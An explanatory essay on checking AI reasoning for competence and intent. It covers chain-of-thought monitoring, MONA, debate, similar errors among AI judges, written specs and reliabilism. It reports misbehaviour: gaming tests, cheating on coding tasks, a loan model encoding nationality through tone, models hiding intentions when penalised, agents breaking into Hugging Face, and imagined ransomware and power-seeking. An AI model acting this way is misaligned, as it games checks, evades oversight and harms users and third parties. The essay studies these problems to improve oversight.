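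The method predicts the right decision very well in this invented world. It is wrong only because someone decided that lenders may not use nationality, which no rule of inference implies. A competence check could even favour the unfair text. The teacher has $355 a year to spare, which is very little disposable income, so the harsher rewrite is the better reasoned of the two.

An intent check therefore needs norms of conduct that somebody has to set. In a less obvious case, a model that has to make a program pass its tests could edit the tests instead of fixing the program. Programmers sometimes have good reasons to change a test, so whether this is misconduct depends on what the user or employer permits.

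Written reasoning also has to meet different requirements when it is checked for intent. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, recommends monitoring chains of thought for "the intent to misbehave", though it concedes that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues report in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that this can work far better than monitoring only a model's actions and outputs. They also found that GPT-4o could monitor o3-mini, a stronger model, for cheating on programming tasks.

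A weaker monitor can do this because recognising a plan to fake a test result takes less skill than solving the problem. It doesn't have to check the mathematics around the plan, so it can work even when the method is unfamiliar. But it does need text that it can follow and that reflects what the model is doing. The loan rewrites were readable but hid important information.

Swapping the nationalities exposed the loan model's bias without anyone reading its reasoning. But such a test works only if somebody already suspects the cause and the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. A model with a hidden aim might behave differently when tested, so readable reasoning may remain important for checking intent, even where competence can be checked without it, as it was for the Riemann proof.

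### People who approve each step

Ought's *The spectrum* (2022), by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, argues that people should supervise how AI systems work instead of training them on results. (Ought was a research organisation that developed AI tools for reasoning.) People often trust a plan before they can see its result. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying them.

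Stuhlmüller and Byun want AI to help with questions such as the long-term effects of a vaccine or a policy, where results come too late to train on. They propose dividing a long task into short steps that make sense on their own, so that people can demonstrate or judge each one. To find out whether iron supplements would help someone, for example, a system might search for studies, discard those with unsuitable participants or weak designs, and summarise the rest. Supervising the steps would also remove the incentive to game a measure of the result, for instance by tampering with the sensors that record it.

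The telescope shows that people can reasonably trust a process in advance, but not that they can do without results. Engineers trust a module largely because they have tested it and others like it. Judging the steps of a thirty-year forecast is harder when nobody has seen how earlier thirty-year forecasts turned out.

Ought also foresaw a commercial problem. Developers can nearly always improve a system's score by training all its parts together on the final result, but the parts then stop doing the separate jobs that people gave them. Outcome checks now dominate the training of reasoning models.

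Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that approving an AI's steps amounts to supervising its process, because each step results from thinking that nobody supervised. Byrnes also thinks an auditor will often lack the knowledge to choose between steps. Suppose an AI is designing an aircraft and proposes asking a bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel. An auditor can see that the question is sensible, but to train the AI to make progress, the auditor has to recognise that it is more useful than a thousand others that sound equally sensible. That could take almost as much work as designing the aircraft.

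Training that rewards results may reward a model for gaining a little power or access that nobody notices, and the model may then learn to take more. Byrnes accepts that judging each action before it happens avoids this problem, but he expects it to severely limit advanced AI, perhaps so much that the AI could do nothing significant.

That prediction assumes an AI that learns much as a brain does, mainly from the consequences of its own actions. Byrnes warns that the prediction may not apply to language models. An auditor can also ask the AI to explain why a step is useful. This helps an honest AI pass on what it has learned, but it rewards any explanation that persuades the auditor, true or not.

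### What MONA gives up

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the action with the highest value of

reward now + expected rewards later.

MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's judgement:

reward now + overseer's approval now.

In approving an action, the overseer predicts how useful it will be without seeing its results. A model can still learn long plans this way, but a step gets credit only if the overseer can see its value in advance.

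Farquhar and colleagues tried this on programming problems. One model wrote ten test cases, and another scored them for correctness but not for how well they covered the problem. The first model then wrote a program and earned a reward for passing its own tests. Suppose the task is to write a function that recognises prime numbers. Ten tests that use only primes are all correct, but a program that always answers "yes" will pass them.

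Easy tests and thorough tests might both score 1 for correctness. If the program then passes all the easy tests but only 70% of the thorough ones, the totals are 2 and 1.7, so ordinary training favours easy tests. MONA trains the test-writing step on the correctness score alone, which is 1 in both cases, so it doesn't reward the model for making the tests easy.

The experiment's results fit this reasoning. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on better tests the researchers had held back. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the programs were much better. The researchers repeated both kinds of training ten times.

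This is good evidence that MONA removes the incentive, but the setting was artificial. The tasks had only two steps, and the model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, is now old. It was already good at programming, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as writing a program that contains the expected answers to its tests.

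The approval also must not depend on what happens next. In the loan task, the researchers tried basing it on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made from each rewrite. The model being trained soon learned to convey nationality to the copy. Math-Shepherd's labels have the same weakness, because they also depend on what another model manages to do with a step.

The drawback is that a model trained with MONA would probably never learn to play AlphaGo's move 37, whose value no overseer could have foreseen. Farquhar and colleagues accept this, arguing that the move was good because the rules of Go define winning exactly. When the reward may be wrong, a high-scoring strategy that nobody understands could be a discovery or a way of exploiting the error, and people may be unable to tell which.

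False rejections are therefore part of the design. MONA only requires the overseer to withhold credit from plans whose value the overseer can't see, even if the overseer can't tell whether they are bad. This is a sensible way to limit what a powerful model learns to do, but it doesn't help much in finding out which methods work. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems, where they think the possible harm is still limited.

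An overseer could approve more plans by consulting a research team or a prediction market, where traders bet on how an action will turn out. But this lets people with other interests set the standard. Traders might notice the nationality hidden in a loan rewrite, correctly predict that the rewrite would lead to a high score, and bid up its price without telling anyone why.

### Judging by results

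*Beneficial Misalignment* (Cheung, 2026) takes the opposite view. The paper discusses research that measures AI systems by how closely their internal activity resembles a brain's, which that field calls "alignment". Cheung thinks this is useful while machines are worse than people, since a robot that walks like a human is probably walking well. But he argues that forcing a machine to process information exactly as people do would limit it to human performance. He would instead judge it by whether it achieves goals people care about, such as cures and discoveries. He makes an exception for models meant to explain the brain, because they need to resemble it.

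If people can measure a result well, they don't need to ask whether the method looks human. Cheung's argument therefore doesn't depend on how often strange reasoning is good, which his main example, move 37, can't show because it is a single brilliant move.

Philosophers have developed a more careful version of this idea for computer simulations, which may involve far more steps than a person could examine. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, argue that researchers can be justified in believing a simulation's results if the process that produced them is reliable. They call this view computational reliabilism, and Durán has since extended it to a broader range of algorithms. They list four sources of evidence for reliability:

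- verification and validation, which ask whether the program computes what it should and whether its results match the world
- robustness analysis, which examines whether the results survive changes to the model
- the record of earlier successes and failures
- expert knowledge.

The last item involves experts again, but in a different role. They help establish whether the whole process deserves trust, and each step doesn't have to look familiar to them. For example, an expert who knows that a model leaves out air resistance can say which of its results to doubt.

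The philosopher Paul Humphreys objected that counting successes ignores how bad the failures are. Suppose one system makes a mistake in 1 case in 1,000, and each mistake costs $100. Another makes a mistake in 1 case in 10,000, but each mistake costs $1 million. The second system is right more often, yet its mistakes cost an average of $100 per case, compared with 10 cents for the first.

*In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) discusses the real case of the Ariane 5 rocket, whose guidance software had worked on Ariane 4. On Ariane 5's first flight, in 1996, a number for horizontal velocity exceeded 32,767, the largest value the software had space to store for it. The rocket veered off course and destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch.

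Durán replies that such errors occur when some indicator of reliability is missing, incorrect or inadequate. This fits Ariane 5 well, because the software's record came from a rocket with different flight dynamics and so didn't establish that it would be reliable in Ariane 5's flight conditions. But after a disaster, someone can nearly always name a check that would have prevented it. Durán's reply is more useful if people have to say in advance which checks are enough.

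Results are also a poor standard when they arrive late. Ruling out even a 1% failure rate takes about 300 cases without a failure, and if each result takes ten years, the model will be obsolete before anyone knows whether to trust it. Measuring an early sign, such as a blood test result instead of long-term survival, can shorten the wait, but a model may learn to improve the sign without improving the patient's health. If a single failure would be irreversible, waiting for failures is not an acceptable way to measure the failure rate.

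Even quick and accurate results don't settle questions of intent. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that has to make a profit and discovers that it can do so with ransomware. A check that counted only profit would pass the agent, because the money would be real.

### Formal rules

Formal rules avoid many of these problems, because a program can check a proof without waiting for results, however unfamiliar the method. Durán notes that formal verification would have caught the Ariane error, since a program can prove or fail to prove the statement "this number never exceeds 32,767".

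Few important questions can be settled by formal proof. A program can prove that a dosing calculator never returns more than a stated maximum, but not that the maximum is safe, because that depends on the patients. Someone also has to choose which property to prove, and the engineers who reused the Ariane software had not thought of the one that would have exposed its fault.

Formal rules can still cover parts of a task. An ordinary program could delete the nationality field from a loan application before it reached a model, so that no decision could depend on that field, though one might still depend on a name or a birthplace. A computer can also prevent a model from changing a test file, whatever the model's reasoning. But nobody has a comparable rule for "do not mislead the customer". When developers replace a norm like that with something a program can check, such as a list of forbidden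 phrases, a model can avoid every phrase on the list and still mislead the customer.

### Other AI systems

AI judges can read far more than people and may be able to follow reasoning that people can't, but they still make many mistakes when they grade reasoning alone. Debate is one proposal for helping them, or human judges who know less than the model they are judging. Two models argue for different answers and try to expose each other's errors, and the judge decides which is right. The debate is meant to narrow a long argument to one disputed point that even a weak judge can check.

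In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate with questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Human judges answered 60% correctly without help and 88% with debates, while model judges improved from 48% to 76%. The debaters could quote the story, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine, so both sides could argue from checkable evidence. Later that year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on tasks where the debaters had no such extra information, and found mixed results compared with letting the judge answer alone. Debate may therefore help less when the judge can't check a method's crucial step, however clearly each side explains it.

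AI judges may also share the errors of the models they judge. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar two models' mistakes are. Like Cohen's kappa, their measure corrects for chance agreement, which they set at the level expected from two independent models with the same accuracies. It also accounts for the probability each model gives each answer, and it counts two models that choose different wrong answers as disagreeing.

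Nine models judged answers from 39 others without seeing an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked a smaller model from the same family right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B right 67% of the time. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the smaller Qwen model scored only 41% and the Llama model 51%. Better models also tend to resemble good judges, so the researchers controlled for accuracy. The preference remained, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65.

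In a comparison of 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. This limits what a panel of model judges can achieve. Suppose three judges each miss 10% of flaws. If their misses are independent, all three will miss only 0.1% of flaws. If half of each judge's misses are shared by all three, the panel will miss about 5%, or fifty times as many.

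The evidence is limited because these models are now old, the similarity scores come from multiple-choice answers rather than reasoning steps, and Goel and colleagues say they have shown a correlation, not a cause. But nothing in their results suggests the problem will go away as models improve. A developer who wants an independent opinion should measure how far the judge's errors overlap with the model's, because choosing a judge from another company may not be enough.

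More encouragingly, the same study found that a model can outperform the standard it is trained on. The researchers trained larger models on answers from smaller ones, some of which were wrong. They then tested each larger model on new questions that the smaller model got wrong but the larger one could get right after training on correct answers. When trained on the smaller model's answers instead, the larger model still got about 72% of these questions right. It also improved more on tasks where the two models' errors differed more at the start. A weaker judge can therefore be useful, especially if it makes different mistakes from the model it judges.

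### Written specifications and people outside the company

Most of what AI companies want from their models concerns conduct, so they have to write it down. Developers then have a judge, usually another AI, compare a model's actions with this document, which some call a "spec" and others a "constitution", and reward the model accordingly. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes this method in *An Alien Mind* (2026) and considers it very effective in the average case.

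Written rules have an advantage over an annotator's unexplained approval because people can read and criticise them, and point out where a model breaks them. But a document can't cover every situation. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pachocki reports that the agents followed a rule against manipulating people but did other things that went against the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere. He calls the method brittle because it depends on which situations the training covered and how well the model extends the rules to new ones.

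A company that writes the rules, trains the judge and reports the results is assessing its own work. Pachocki wants companies' voluntary safety commitments to become "widely mandated safety bars", which outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. Such rules would help determine whether a company may continue to develop more powerful models, but they would not establish who decides what counts as a good loan decision or a good diagnosis.

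The company has no special claim to decide some of those questions. Legislatures decide whether lenders may consider nationality in lending decisions, and a patient can decide how much pain to accept for a longer life. Outsiders can also do harm by prescribing methods. A regulator who required models to reason as today's specialists do would turn the specialists' mistakes into law. Outsiders can avoid much of this risk by specifying the results a system must achieve and the conduct it must avoid, and leaving the method open.

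### Leaving the reasoning alone

Pachocki thinks developers should reward the outcome during training and not supervise the chain of thought. The model then has no direct incentive to hide a bad plan in its text, and a monitor can read the text to find out what the model is planning. He says that OpenAI hid the chains of thought of o1-preview, its first reasoning model, mainly to avoid pressure to make them look acceptable.

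This conflicts with the process supervision that OpenAI promoted in 2023. If developers use a model's written steps to train it to be more competent, they may no longer be able to use those steps as evidence of its intent. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising "bad thoughts" didn't stop most misbehaviour but led models to hide their intentions. Google accidentally penalised written reasoning, with a similar effect.

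However, leaving the text alone doesn't guarantee that it will be candid. In one run of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the penalty, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model still left nationality out and conveyed it through tone. The researchers think the model already tended to avoid the subject before this training.

Pachocki himself says monitoring is becoming less dependable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, conversations with other AIs and the use of tools, and developers have to supervise many of those exchanges. Models are also getting better at reasoning about and manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down, which leaves a monitor with less to read. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced tests of how well people can monitor chains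 of thought. In *An Alien Mind*, a commentary with the same main title as Pachocki's essay, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) calls the poor monitorability of OpenAI's Astra models alarming.

Pachocki hopes to combine written reasoning with monitors that read a network's internal activity. These monitors also need to be kept out of training, because a model trained against one might learn to evade it.

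His position is more compatible with MONA than it first appears. MONA requires someone to approve a model's actions in advance, but those don't have to include its private reasoning. A developer could let the model reason freely, approve only its proposed actions, and reserve the chain of thought for monitoring. The model would still lose strategies whose value the overseer couldn't see, but it would have less reason to disguise its thinking.

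### Does safe AI have to be human-like?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that current methods will produce AI with strange, inhuman motives, and that a powerful AI with such motives would be catastrophic. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who wrote his reply shortly before joining Anthropic, thinks AI may well end up with such motives but doubts that catastrophe follows. He argues that an AI might need almost perfect values if it had full control of the future, but that to follow instructions safely it needs only to refuse opportunities for things like resisting shutdown or seizing power, and its reasons for refusing don't have to resemble a person's.

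Carlsmith compares this with image classifiers, which can be reliable enough to use even though adversarial examples show that they don't see as people do. The comparison is fair about competence but less reassuring about intent, because one mislabelled photograph does little damage, whereas one successful attempt to seize power could be permanent. Humphreys's objection to counting successes applies fully here.

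Carlsmith also concedes that strange motives are harder to predict in new situations. Familiar reasoning therefore has some value as evidence even when it is no better than unfamiliar reasoning. If a model refuses to help with a fraud because it would hurt the victims, people can guess how it will respond to a different fraud. If it refuses because of some pattern in the request that no one can describe, they have to test each new case. Carlsmith thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on AIs that are smarter than people to turn down power if their motives are alien.

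### A double standard?

In 2019, the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argued that automated decisions may face an unrealistically high standard because people overestimate how transparent human decisions are. A judge, for example, gives reasons for a sentence, and nobody asks for a record of what happened in the judge's brain. Zerilli and colleagues thought that AI should have to explain its decisions in the same everyday terms of reasons and aims, rather than by exposing its internal workings.

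The complaint is strongest when the question is whether a model is competent. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they could see that it did. A hospital that accepts evidence from trials for a drug has no obvious reason to reject equally good evidence for a diagnostic model.

Everyday explanations are a weaker safeguard than the proposal suggests, though. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it had carried the 1 was the kind a person would give, but it was apparently false. People's accounts of their own thinking can also be false, which is a reason to trust explanations from both people and models less.

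Some reasons to ask more of AI also have nothing to do with transparency. If a thousand doctors each make a mistake in 1% of cases, their mistakes will partly differ, and a second doctor will often catch what the first one missed. A thousand copies of one model are likely to make the same mistake on the same patient, so asking another copy adds little, although a developer who finds the mistake can correct every copy at once. People also have long experience of what other people want and how they behave when nobody is watching, but they don't have that experience with AI. These differences justify more testing and more independent checks for AI than for a person in the same job, but they don't justify requiring it to reach its answers the way a person would.
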